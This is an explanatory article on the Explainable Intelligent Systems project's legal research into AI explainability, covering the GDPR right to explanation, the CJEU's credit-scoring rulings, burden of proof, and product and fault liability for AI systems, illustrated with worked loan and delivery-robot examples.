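# The Explainable Intelligent Systems project's legal research on AI explanation, data protection and liability

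## The project and its legal question

Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) was a German research project on how well people can, and should be able to, understand the decisions of artificial intelligence (AI). Funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, it ran from 2019 to 2024 and brought together computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers at Saarland University, TU Dortmund University and the University of Bayreuth. On its home page, the project named a "context-sensitive framework for explainability" as a major goal, since an explanation that works in one setting may be useless in another. Banks, employers and manufacturers use systems that nobody can fully understand, and some of the people whom these systems reject or injure go to court. The project's lawyers therefore asked, more narrowly, when the law requires an explanation of what the system did and what that explanation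 must contain.

The Volkswagen Foundation's database entry for the project, *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)*, lists a planning grant of €149,900 for April to December 2019. The foundation gave €1,859,990 for the full project, from May 2021 to May 2024. EIS was one of eight research alliances that shared about €12 million, according to TU Dortmund's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions*. The team kept working during the sixteen months between the grants, and in April 2021 the project announced a joint paper by members from all four disciplines.

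The philosopher Lena Kästner led the project, and Georg Borges, professor of law at Saarland University and director of its Institute of Legal Informatics, was the principal investigator for law. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Our Team* page lists three more lawyers at the institute: Bernd Scholl, Afolabi Adekemi and Andreas Sesing, who works on civil law and new technologies. Sesing's publications in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil*) carry the name Sesing up to 2021 and Sesing-Wagenpfeil from 2022. Both he and Borges also wrote on AI outside the project. For example, Borges (2021) examined AI and data protection law in *Potenziale von Künstlicher Intelligenz mit Blick auf das Datenschutzrecht*, written for a different foundation, the Stiftung Datenschutz.

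### Black boxes, whole systems and single decisions

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A lending program might contain a line that refuses applicants with two missed payments, and anyone who reads the code can find it. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit past examples, and usually no single number corresponds to a reason. Computer scientists call such a system a black box because an expert can inspect all the numbers and still be unable to tell why it refused a particular applicant.

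Kevin Baum, a philosopher and computer scientist in the EIS team, told Germany's freedom of information commissioners that some obstacles to understanding algorithmic decision systems are practical and others theoretical (Baum 2019, *Transparenz und Erklärbarkeit algorithmischer Entscheidungssysteme*). The practical ones include trade secrets and the sheer effort involved, and Baum thought a competent, independent testing body could deal with them. With modern machine learning, though, full insight might be impossible even in theory. Baum also described how this affects an official who is supposed to check a computer's recommendation. Suppose she has a piece of evidence against it. If she cannot find out whether the recommendation already reflects that evidence, or how it would change without it, she cannot give the evidence its proper weight, and she must follow or overrule the computer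 almost blindly.

She needs an explanation of one decision, while other people need an explanation of the whole system, and the two can differ. A bank may be able to show that income and existing debt count most across all its applicants, while postcode hardly matters. That is little help to an applicant whose unusual combination of data made the postcode decisive. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, which Sesing co-wrote, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) call an explanation of the whole system global and an explanation of a single output local. Global explanations tend to be complex and to require background knowledge. Local ones are easier to understand but may not be representative of how the system decides in general. The researchers expect people affected by a decision to look mostly for local explanations and regulators for global ones. Baum noted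 that only some methods work for individual cases.

### Explained is not the same as justified

In Borges and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Georg Borges*, an interview at the AI conference AISoLA that seems to date from 2023, Borges also distinguished explainability from justifiability. He said explainability concerns "how a specific decision was actually reached", while justifiability concerns whether the decision is a convincing conclusion from arguments.

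Two invented loan refusals show that a decision can be explained without being justified, or the reverse. In the first, the bank's records show that a rule deducts forty points from anyone born abroad, and that this deduction put the applicant below the threshold. The explanation is complete, but the refusal is unjustified because place of birth is poor evidence of whether someone will repay. In the second, a neural network turns down an applicant whose monthly debts exceed their income. Any loan officer could defend that refusal, but it is unexplained because nobody knows whether the debts or the applicant's first name led to it. This uncertainty matters legally because, if the name tipped the decision, the applicant may have a discrimination complaint even though a fair-minded lender would also have refused the loan.

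Borges offered this as a definition without arguing for it, and usage varied even within the project. In Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Steffen's *Let’s Talk AI with Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil*, from the same interview series, Sesing-Wagenpfeil placed the explainability of an action "close to justification or reasoning" and the explainability of an entity close to transparency. This combines concepts that Borges separates. Borges's usage is more helpful for legal purposes because it allows for cases like the neural network's refusal.

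Other researchers have since drawn much the same distinction but disagree about which side matters more. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) hold that people will accept algorithmic decisions only if they consider them justified, and that describing how a decision came about does not make it justified in their eyes. *Justifiability and AI* also defends justifiability as a goal in its own right, amid criticism that many explanation algorithms merely rationalise decisions after the fact. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, insists on the ability to explain decisions, but thinks this is compatible with opaque systems as long as they support human decision-makers and do not largely replace them.

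Part of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the explanation is clear. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) point out in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision on its merits need its rationale. But if they suspect that the system used a forbidden criterion, they need to know how it actually reached its result, and even the most persuasive justification can't replace that information.

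### From a method to a satisfied demand

The 2021 joint paper also starts from the idea that an explanation is good or bad only relative to a purpose. Langer and colleagues use "desiderata" for everything people want or require of a system, from usability to legal compliance, and describe the steps by which an explanation might help to satisfy them.

The chain begins with an explanation method. This can be a design choice, such as using a small decision tree that an expert can read, or a procedure that extracts information from an opaque model afterwards. The method yields information, which for a refused borrower might be the sentence "with €300 less in monthly debt the application would have succeeded". This information should produce understanding, which also depends on the person. Technical detail that helps an experienced developer may confuse a novice, and somebody under time pressure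 takes in less. Psychologists can measure understanding, for example by having people predict what the system would do with a different applicant. The explanation can help the person reach their goal, such as finding out whether the refusal was fair, only through this understanding. The situation matters at every step, and people may need a deeper understanding where legal rights are at stake.

The chain can help diagnose why an explanation failed. If an applicant still cannot judge whether a refusal was fair after receiving an explanation, the method may have produced the wrong kind of information, or she may have received the right information in a form she could not use.

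The paper distinguishes five classes of people with a stake in a system, and picks out two typical desiderata for each.

| Class | Examples | Typical desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| Users | doctors, loan officers, judges, hiring managers | usability, well-calibrated trust |
| Developers | people who design, program and build the system | verification, performance |
| Affected parties | patients, job or loan applicants, defendants | fairness, morality |
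| Deployers | a hospital manager who introduces a diagnosis system | acceptance, legal compliance |
| Regulators | lawyers, politicians, ethicists | trustworthiness, accountability |

The law matters most directly for deployers, who are responsible for the systems they bring into use and must be able to check that these are safe and do not discriminate. The paper adds that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) arguably requires explanations explicitly. Regulators set the legal norms and want to be able to identify who is to blame when a system does harm. Law also helps decide which desiderata should be satisfied at all. For example, a candidate who fails a recruitment test may want to know exactly how the test produced the score, but the answer could enable later candidates to game the test. The paper leaves it to lawyers and ethicists to decide whether the candidate should get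 the answer anyway. It also asks lawyers to say when a desideratum has been satisfied, for instance by defining a minimum legal standard.

The most useful part of the paper for legal purposes is probably its distinction between two ways of satisfying a desideratum such as fairness. A system satisfies it "substantially" if the system is fair, and "epistemically" if the person concerned can tell whether, and to what extent, the system is fair. Explanations can always contribute to epistemic satisfaction, but they often do nothing directly for substantial satisfaction. For example, an explanation that exposes a discriminatory rule leaves the rule in place. The explanation is still useful in a lawsuit, because a claimant who can show that the rule exists may get a court to act against it.

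Understanding a system better can reduce a user's trust by revealing where the system fails. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, extra information about an automated recruitment system made the system seem more transparent but less acceptable. If the law requires a company to explain its system, people may find the system less acceptable as a result.

All this is a framework for research and does not show that explanations work. The team reviewed more than 100 publications and sorted them by whether they included an empirical investigation. The review lists 35 sources which propose that explanation research can help with legal compliance, and it classifies all of them as having no empirical investigation. When a publication did not name the people who hold a desideratum, the team says it chose them itself, mostly by common sense.

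### The match-making problem

The chain also does not specify how to get from a particular legal provision to a particular explanation method. Sesing-Wagenpfeil called this the core challenge of the project's legal work. A lawyer applies a provision by checking whether the facts meet its requirements. According to Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Steffen's interview, the facts are hard to establish with AI because even computer scientists do not completely understand some systems. On this account, there was still no "match-making" between legal concepts and the technical approaches to opening the black box. The EU's AI Act was still a draft at the time, and Sesing-Wagenpfeil called it "upcoming".

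Suppose a car's emergency braking system misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow and does not brake. A court ruling on the manufacturer's liability may need to establish whether the car had a defect and whether the defect caused the injury. A common type of explanation method produces feature weights, which are numbers for how strongly each part of the input pushed the output one way or the other. The weights might show that the brightness of the road counted heavily towards "shadow", but whether this amounts to a defect depends on how safe such a car ought to be, which the weights cannot show. To establish causation, the court needs to know whether the pedestrian would have escaped injury if the system had recognised her, which depends on speed and braking distance as well as the software. A counterfactual explanation ("with a darker road surface the system would have braked") at least has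 the same form as the causal question, but it covers only the model's output and does not show whether braking would have prevented the injury.

The project took up the problem early. In 2019, Baum and Sesing had a paper accepted for the Fall Academy of the German Foundation for Law and Computer Science, with a talk scheduled for 13 September in Bremen. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *EIS at the 20th Fall Academy of the German Foundation for Law* (2019) gives the paper's title as "Requirements for the Explainability of Machine-aided Decisions". Only the title and this announcement seem to be openly available, so it is unclear which requirements they derived.

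Baum's slides for the commissioners, a separate work by him alone from June of the same year, end with the closely related question of which method suits which task. He proposed first setting out as clearly as possible what claims citizens have and what an explanation should enable them to do, and then using studies to find out which methods achieve this. He was not optimistic about the methods available at the time. Most gave insights mainly into images and video, which is of limited use in public administration, and many of the rest required mathematical knowledge that a case worker or judge is unlikely to have.

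*How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), a paper from outside the project, reached a similarly sober result. It derives the properties that an explanation method would need from each of several legal bases in European and German law. The required properties differ by legal basis, and existing methods do not fully supply them. The worst shortfalls are in correctness, meaning whether the explanation is true to what the model did, and in estimates of how confident one can be in the explanation. The shortfall in correctness is more troubling for a court, because a plausible but false account of the model could lead it to decide a case wrongly, whereas a judge with no account at least knows that one is missing.

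### Who loses when nobody can explain

Courts have to decide cases even when the facts stay unclear, and the burden of proof determines which party loses if a disputed fact cannot be established. In a civil case, the claimant normally bears this burden, at least for the facts on which the claim rests. An injured person who has to prove a defect inside a black box, a system whose workings nobody can follow, may therefore lose a valid case.

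A small change in the wording of a provision can shift the burden of proof. Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Steffen discuss a rule that applies "if x" and one that applies "except for not x". The two are logically equivalent but differ in legal effect. Under a rule that makes a manufacturer liable if the product was defective, the injured person must prove the defect. If the rule instead makes the manufacturer liable except where the product was free of defects, the manufacturer must prove that it was, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

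A presumption is a more limited device. It treats one fact as proved once a party has shown certain others, unless the opponent rebuts it. Hacker (2022), writing when the EU's liability rules for AI were still proposals, suggested rebuttable presumptions of defectiveness and causality for models such as those used in credit scoring, which unavoidably harm some people because they are designed to rank and reject people. Under such a rule, a rejected applicant would not have to show how the model works internally. To rebut the presumption, the company would have to produce evidence about its own system, which it is usually in a better position to do.

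## Explaining a refused contract under the GDPR

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit assessment company that carried out the check, had arrived at its rating. Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), deals directly with what the GDPR requires a company to explain.

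Austria's data protection authority had already ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the rating. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything it had not yet told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that nobody could understand the score from that, and its decision became final. The company disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that it had done enough. CK sued again. The company's information also appeared to be wrong, because the score it had given CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna Administrative Court asked the CJEU what an explanation must contain and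 whether the customer must be able to check it.

### What the regulation promises

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to Borges, German lawyers agree that this is a prohibition, although the wording suggests a right that people have to invoke. A minority thought that the article didn't cover refusing a contract, presumably because a refusal leaves the applicant's legal position unchanged. Borges sided with the majority and found the minority view odd, since a rejected loan applicant especially needs protection.

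The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

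How much Article 22 prohibits depends on the meaning of "necessary". Borges reported that German commentators read the word so broadly that a credit decision based on a score counts as necessary for the loan contract, which removes most of the prohibition for contracts. Borges welcomed this result because the alternative would be to make companies employ people to formally approve a computer's decisions. But Borges also concluded from this reading that Article 22 cannot protect anyone against decisions that are wrong in substance.

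Three further provisions, in the same words, require the controller to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14(2)(g) when the data come from elsewhere, and Article 15(1)(h) when the person asks for access. The word "explanation" does not appear in these provisions or among the safeguards in Article 22. Recital 71 does mention a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding by themselves.

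### The dispute over a right to explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of individual decisions. They distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given afterwards, and explanations of a system in general from explanations of a single result. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 arise before a decision exists, so they can cover only a general description of the system. Article 15 repeats their wording and should therefore mean the same. Recital 71 does mention an explanation, but the legislature left it out of the binding list in Article 22. On this reading, a credit agency could tell everyone that it considers payment history and address without ever telling a rejected applicant what counted against her.

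Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They wanted courts to interpret this right functionally, so that the information at least enables people to use their other rights. In *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation* (2020), Brkan and Bonnet note that many authors had argued that the GDPR establishes a right to explanation.

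The argument from identical wording is the hardest to answer. In *Right to explanation*, Radtke responds by pointing to the structure of the regulation. A request for access would be pointless if the controller could just repeat its advance notice, and after the decision the controller knows more and can be more specific. Radtke adds that the CJEU had already held, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that Article 15 creates a "genuine right of access", unlike Articles 13 and 14. This seems convincing, because the same phrase can call for different information depending on when somebody asks.

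Before 2025, Austrian decisions differed on how much had to be disclosed. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, describes a 2020 decision in which the data protection authority required a company to disclose the input variables, where they came from, how they influenced the result, and why the person received a particular rating. In 2024, the Federal Administrative Court required disclosure of only the principle of the calculation and the parameters used, not the formula.

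Among the EIS lawyers, Sesing wrote most directly on the subject, in a 2021 article for the German journal MMR on the scope and extent of transparency in automated decision-making under the GDPR. Only the title seems to be openly available, so it is unclear how much transparency he thought the GDPR requires when trade secrets are involved or a system is too complex to describe. In the interview by Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Steffen, he cites the article when he says that technical methods can explain both how a system works and how it reached a particular decision. Wachter and colleagues had based their argument on the same two levels of explanation.

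Borges's position is easier to establish, though it comes from the 2021 report written outside the project. Borges doubted that Article 15 entitles anyone to learn the factual basis of a particular decision. The right to a copy of one's data covers everything the controller holds, but does not show which items went into the decision. A complaint can fail as a result, because a person who has to prove that a decision rested on a wrong fact must first find out which facts it rested on. Borges therefore suggested considering a new duty to record the factual basis of algorithmic decisions and a right to be told it. A machine can store this information far more cheaply than a human decision-maker can, but Borges warned against keeping all of it indefinitely, partly for data protection reasons.

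### When a score is already a decision

CK's case also raised the question of who owed her the explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score, but the phone operator had refused the contract. If only the refusal counts as a decision, Article 22 applies to the operator alone.

The CJEU (2023) dealt with this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and put CK's case on hold in the meantime. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, the agency told her the number and outlined its methods, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret and pointed out that its clients made the actual decisions. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case saw that if the bank, and not SCHUFA, counted as the decision-maker, she could not get an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had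 calculated the score.

The court held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases" to show that the score significantly affected the applicant. The outcome therefore depends on how clients use a score, and an agency whose clients treat it as one consideration among several may still fall outside Article 22.

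Most German legal writers had taken the opposite view, that a score merely prepares a decision, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar line under an older statute. Borges found this view convincing because the prohibition is so rigid, but saw that it left a gap, since a loan officer can hardly check an agency's rating without knowing the underlying facts or the calculation. Borges wanted to close the gap with separate legislation on the quality of automated ratings. The CJEU instead brought scores under the existing prohibition, which gives applicants a claim against the agency but also makes the agency's whole business depend on an exception. Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) notes that the Wiesbaden court then had to examine whether German law provides such an exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, since the German statute regulates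 the use of scores but not their calculation.

### What the company has to explain

In CK's case, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It reasoned that people can't sensibly express a view on a decision, or contest it, without understanding the reasons for it, so the information has to be good enough for them to use those rights. This purpose-based reasoning is close to the functional reading that Selbst and Powles had proposed. The court used recital 71 to support its reading of Article 15, so the recital's lack of binding force did not matter.

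The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, even if the system is complex. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, which is more than Borges had expected Article 15 to require. Neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because an ordinary person could not follow either.

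To compare the options, suppose an agency starts every applicant at 600 points. It adds 8 points for each year at the current address, up to ten years, and deducts 60 for each missed payment and 15 for each credit enquiry in the past six months. A phone company refuses anyone with fewer than 580 points. One applicant moved a year ago, has never missed a payment and has three enquiries on file. Her score is 600 + 8 − 45 = 563, so she is 17 points short.

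| What the agency discloses | What the applicant receives | Position after the 2025 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | 600 + 8 × years − 60 × missed payments − 15 × enquiries | Not enough by itself if the formula is complex |
| The main factors in general | "Missed payments count most" | Doubtful, since it does not explain her result |
| The main factors in her case | "Three recent enquiries cost you 45 points" | Probably enough if it is true and she also learns which other data the agency used |
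| The change that would have reversed the result | "With one enquiry instead of three, you would have got the contract" | A national court may find it sufficient |

The general list of factors would mislead her, because missed payments played no part in her refusal. The formula is more useful here than the court's remarks might suggest, because anyone could apply it by hand. But a real scoring model may have hundreds of variables or be a black box.

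The last row is a counterfactual explanation. With one enquiry instead of three, the applicant would have passed with 593 points, but with two she would still have failed with 578. She would also have passed with three enquiries if she had lived at her address for four years (587 points), though three years would not have been enough (579). An agency can find such changes by altering the input data and observing the output, even if the system is a black box. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the scholars who had denied the right in 2017, later proposed this type of explanation with Russell.

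The court allowed for counterfactual explanations without requiring them. It said the Vienna court "could, inter alia" find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Radtke expects controllers to use this method well beyond CK's case. Hospes and colleagues think counterfactuals may not convey enough in other cases, and they consider it unsettled how far an explanation must concern the individual decision. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had wanted the company to describe its criteria and their weighting, but the judgment does not expressly demand the weights.

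### An explanation, but an accurate one?

Metikoš (2025) objects in *A Procedural Sedative* that the GDPR provides "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". Since the court did not require technical information, controllers produce and select the explanations themselves, and they have an interest in not being held responsible. For some opaque models, different explanation methods give contradictory accounts, and outsiders without technical information could hardly tell which, if any, is right. Metikoš fears that explanations will calm people without helping them to challenge anything.

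The scoring example shows that an agency can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose two of the three enquiries belong to somebody else with the same name. If the agency tells the applicant that she would have got the contract with one enquiry instead of three, she will probably notice the error. But the agency could equally truthfully tell her that four years at her address would have been enough, and she would learn nothing about the mistake. Article 15 separately entitles her to see her personal data, and the CJEU referred to this right when it discussed the accuracy of the input. However, she would have to think of asking for the data and then recognise which entry mattered.

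The objection goes too far as a statement of the law. The controller must describe the procedure "actually applied", so a false account breaches Article 15. The court also said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the "actual" profiling and the result it had communicated to CK. But CK did not obtain a reliable way to check the answer. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, the value she had received for each factor, the intervals within which different data receive the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, calculated by the same rule. With this she could have tested whether the company applied its stated method consistently. The CJEU did not adopt this proposal. CK had grounds for suspicion only because two results contradicted each other, and most rejected customers will see only one result.

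The court's treatment of trade secrets offers a partial reply. A company that considers some of the information protected must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, because national law cannot fix the result of that weighing in advance. Radtke reads the judgment as allowing a court to examine an algorithm without showing it to the customer, if the court needs it to assess the company's explanation. On that reading, a court can check whether the explanation is accurate, but only in disputes that reach it.

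Metikoš expects the procedure to cause delay because the authorities are already overburdened. CK's case, over a contract worth €120 a year, lends this some support, since more than five years passed between her victory in October 2019 and the CJEU's answer. For important decisions, Metikoš would prefer models simple enough for people to read directly, like the four-part formula in the example. Such models would prevent the accuracy problem, but neither the GDPR nor the CJEU requires them.

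### What remains unsettled

The ruling leaves national courts to decide much, including whether a given counterfactual is good enough and how much secrecy a company can claim. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, by Metikoš and Ausloos, examines cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU and finds similar questions about the right's scope and content and how to balance it against other interests. Metikoš and Ausloos expect these questions to recur under the AI Act, which has its own right to explanation in Article 86. By November 2024 the CJEU had received a first request to interpret that article, in *Yettel Bulgaria*.

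Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposed text, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This is close to the generous reading that Borges had found among German commentators. If adopted, the change would let companies lawfully automate more refusals, and customers like CK would depend more on the explanation because the prohibition would protect them less often.

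## Proving liability for an injury caused by AI

If a company refuses a customer a contract, the customer can demand an explanation under the GDPR. A person injured by a machine usually wants compensation, and an explanation matters to her mainly because she may have to prove in court what went wrong.

Suppose a delivery company uses a small robot that drives along pavements. Its vision system is a neural network trained on street scenes to tell people from objects. One evening a woman crouches to tie her shoe, and the robot drives into her at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. She falls and breaks her wrist. The robot's log shows that the network had labelled her a bag. The company says she stepped out of a doorway right in front of the robot, while she says she had been crouching there for several seconds.

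She can sue the company that operates the robot, the manufacturer, or both. Germany makes the keepers of most motor vehicles liable without fault, but this example assumes that those rules do not cover the robot.

### The claim against the operator

Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, anyone who unlawfully injures another person's body or health, whether intentionally or negligently, must pay for the damage. The woman must prove her injury and the resulting loss, which is easy. She must also prove that the operator breached a duty of care, that the breach was at least negligent, and that it caused the accident.

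No human did anything wrong at the moment of the collision, so the injured woman has to look for an earlier mistake. The operator might have chosen an unsuitable robot, ignored a warning or neglected maintenance. If she finds out that nobody had cleaned the camera for a month, she still has to show that the dirt caused the network to classify her as a bag, since the network might have made the same mistake with a clean lens. An expert could digitally remove the smear from the recorded image and run the network on it again. If the output changes to "person", the dirt probably mattered. If it stays "bag", the operator's carelessness made no difference and her claim fails.

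The experiment can't show how often a careful operator cleans a camera, and the law has few specific answers to such questions. In the interview by Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Steffen, Sesing-Wagenpfeil told engineers that lawyers often have to reply that no particular rule exists, but that reasonable care will at least protect against liability. He would like lawyers and engineers to develop technical standards together, which lawyers could also use as a checklist for identifying faulty products. But standards may not settle the question of liability. In *KI-Haftungsfragen*, Wilmer asks whether someone who follows them can ever be careless, and whether it is enough that an AI system makes fewer errors than people do.

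The woman would have had an easier case against the employer of a human courier. Under section 831, an employer is liable for damage that a worker unlawfully causes on the job, unless the employer chose and supervised the worker with proper care. The employer has to prove that care, because this is the kind of exception that Sesing-Wagenpfeil described. Replacing the courier with a robot moves the burden of proof to the victim, unless courts apply section 831 to machines by analogy, which Wilmer considers conceivable.

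### The claim against the manufacturer

Germany's Product Liability Act of 1989 makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving an exception, for instance that nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product came onto the market.

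Filikhina (2021) listed several possible gaps in these rules, including their coverage of software without a physical carrier and of products that change after release. The first gap does not matter here, because the robot is a physical product that includes its software. Proving the defect is harder. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), which works through cases involving cleaning robots and delivery drones, attributes the difficulty of proving a defect or fault to features of AI including opacity, unpredictability and continuous learning.

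| What the woman must prove | How the black box gets in her way | What an explanation could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator was careless | She cannot easily tell which precautions would have helped | Whether a clean lens would have changed the output | How much care the law requires |
| The carelessness caused the injury | The network may have failed for an unrelated reason | Whether dirt or something else led to the label "bag" | Whether the robot could have stopped in time |
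| The robot was defective | Nobody can read the reason for the error from the network's numbers | That the network relies on people standing upright | Whether people are entitled to expect better |
| The defect caused the injury | She cannot tell what a better network would have done | Whether a retrained network recognises her in the same image | Whether the robot could have stopped in time |

Physics and the log are enough to work out whether the robot could have stopped in time. Suppose it was moving at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It travels 0.45 metres before braking and 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres while braking, so it needs 1.2 metres to stop. If the woman was crouching three metres ahead, a correct label would have prevented the accident. If she appeared 80 centimetres ahead, the robot would have hit her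 even with a perfect vision system, though at a lower speed.

### When is a learning system defective?

Borges addressed liability for AI in "AI Systems and Product Liability" (2021) and in an overview of the EU's plans, *Liability for AI Systems Under Current and Future Law* (2023). The second article is behind a paywall, and without the text of either, it is unclear how Borges would judge whether a learning system is defective. Lerch, a former member of the same Saarland institute, gives a detailed answer in *All Agents Created Equal?* (2023), which distinguishes a system's behaviour, meaning which output follows from which input, from the reasoning that produces it. Liability usually depends directly on the behaviour, because the behaviour causes the damage.

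Lerch compares rule-based systems with learned ones. If a robot's program contains a rule such as "stop if anything is less than a metre ahead", experts can check whether the program follows the rule and whether the rule is right, although they cannot guarantee that the sensors will always work. Where safety is at stake, the law in effect requires the program to be correct. A neural network only approximates the desired behaviour. Developers can test it, but they generally cannot prove that it will always recognise a person. Lerch therefore thinks the law may tolerate some inaccuracy in learned systems and hold rule-based systems to stricter safety standards.

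This would be awkward because a manufacturer could lower the standard for its product by choosing technology that is harder to examine. Lerch also asks whether the law may require explicit rules where a product must guarantee a certain behaviour. Such rules seem the better approach for the delivery robot, since a simple distance sensor could stop the wheels whatever output the network produces from the image. If such a sensor was available at a reasonable cost, a court could find the robot defective for lacking one without anyone having to explain the network.

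Some legal scholars have proposed judging AI by its average performance instead of by a single failure. The result depends on which cases are averaged. Suppose a delivery robot fails to detect one in 10,000 pedestrians who are standing and one in 50 who are crouching, and that one pedestrian in a hundred is crouching. Overall, it misses about three in 10,000. If human couriers miss five in 10,000, the robot is safer on average, but it is still 200 times as likely to miss a crouching person as a standing one. Whether this is a defect is a legal question, but a pedestrian injured while crouching can raise it only if someone has tested the robot on crouching people. For this purpose, test results are more useful than an explanation of how the robot's network misread one image, because a single error does not reveal a pattern.

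### The AI Liability Directive that never came

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, one to update product liability rules and one to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove. The second, the AI Liability Directive, would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. The claimant would first have had to present a plausible case and make a proportionate attempt to get the evidence from the defendant. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

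The proposal also contained a rebuttable "presumption of causality", described in a briefing for the European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (Madiega, 2023). It covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output. In the robot case, the woman would still have had to prove that the operator had negligently left the camera dirty and that the label "bag" led to her injury. The court could have presumed that the dirt influenced the label if this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

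Borges (2023), in *The Manufacturer's Liability for AI Systems under Current and Future Law*, concluded that the two proposals reduced the existing gap in liability, especially where it came from problems of proof, but left a gap in the substance of fault-based liability. Borges called for more ambitious legislation. The robot case suggests why easier proof of causation is not always enough. If the operator had cleaned the camera and followed every instruction, it would not help the woman, because the operator would not be at fault.

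Spindler's *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also argued for stricter liability. Hacker wrote on the Oxford Law Blogs (2023) that the Commission's proposals were "half-hearted" and that a single, fully harmonised regulation should replace them. The European Parliament had already gone further in 2020. A factsheet by Axel Voss (2020), a member of the Parliament, outlines a regulation under which operators of high-risk AI would be liable without fault and other operators only for fault. The Commission's proposal only provided for a review of whether strict operator liability was needed, five years after the deadline for national implementation, as GOERG's *KI-Systeme* (2024) notes.

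In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal also removed the promised review, and the woman's claim against the operator still depends on the ordinary German rules.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The other proposal became Directive 2024/2853. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026)). The German government introduced its implementing bill in February 2026 as the first comprehensive reform of the field since 1989 (Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). The Bundestag passed it in the week of 8 October, according to a statement by the governing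 coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new law applies from 9 December and covers apps, software and AI systems. The old rules still apply to a robot that came onto the market earlier, even if it injures someone years later.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, so a developer who sells only the vision system can be liable as well. Courts judging whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release. Lerch pointed out that this addresses a known difficulty with self-learning systems but leaves more basic questions open, such as what counts as a defect in a learned system and whether anyone could have discovered it.

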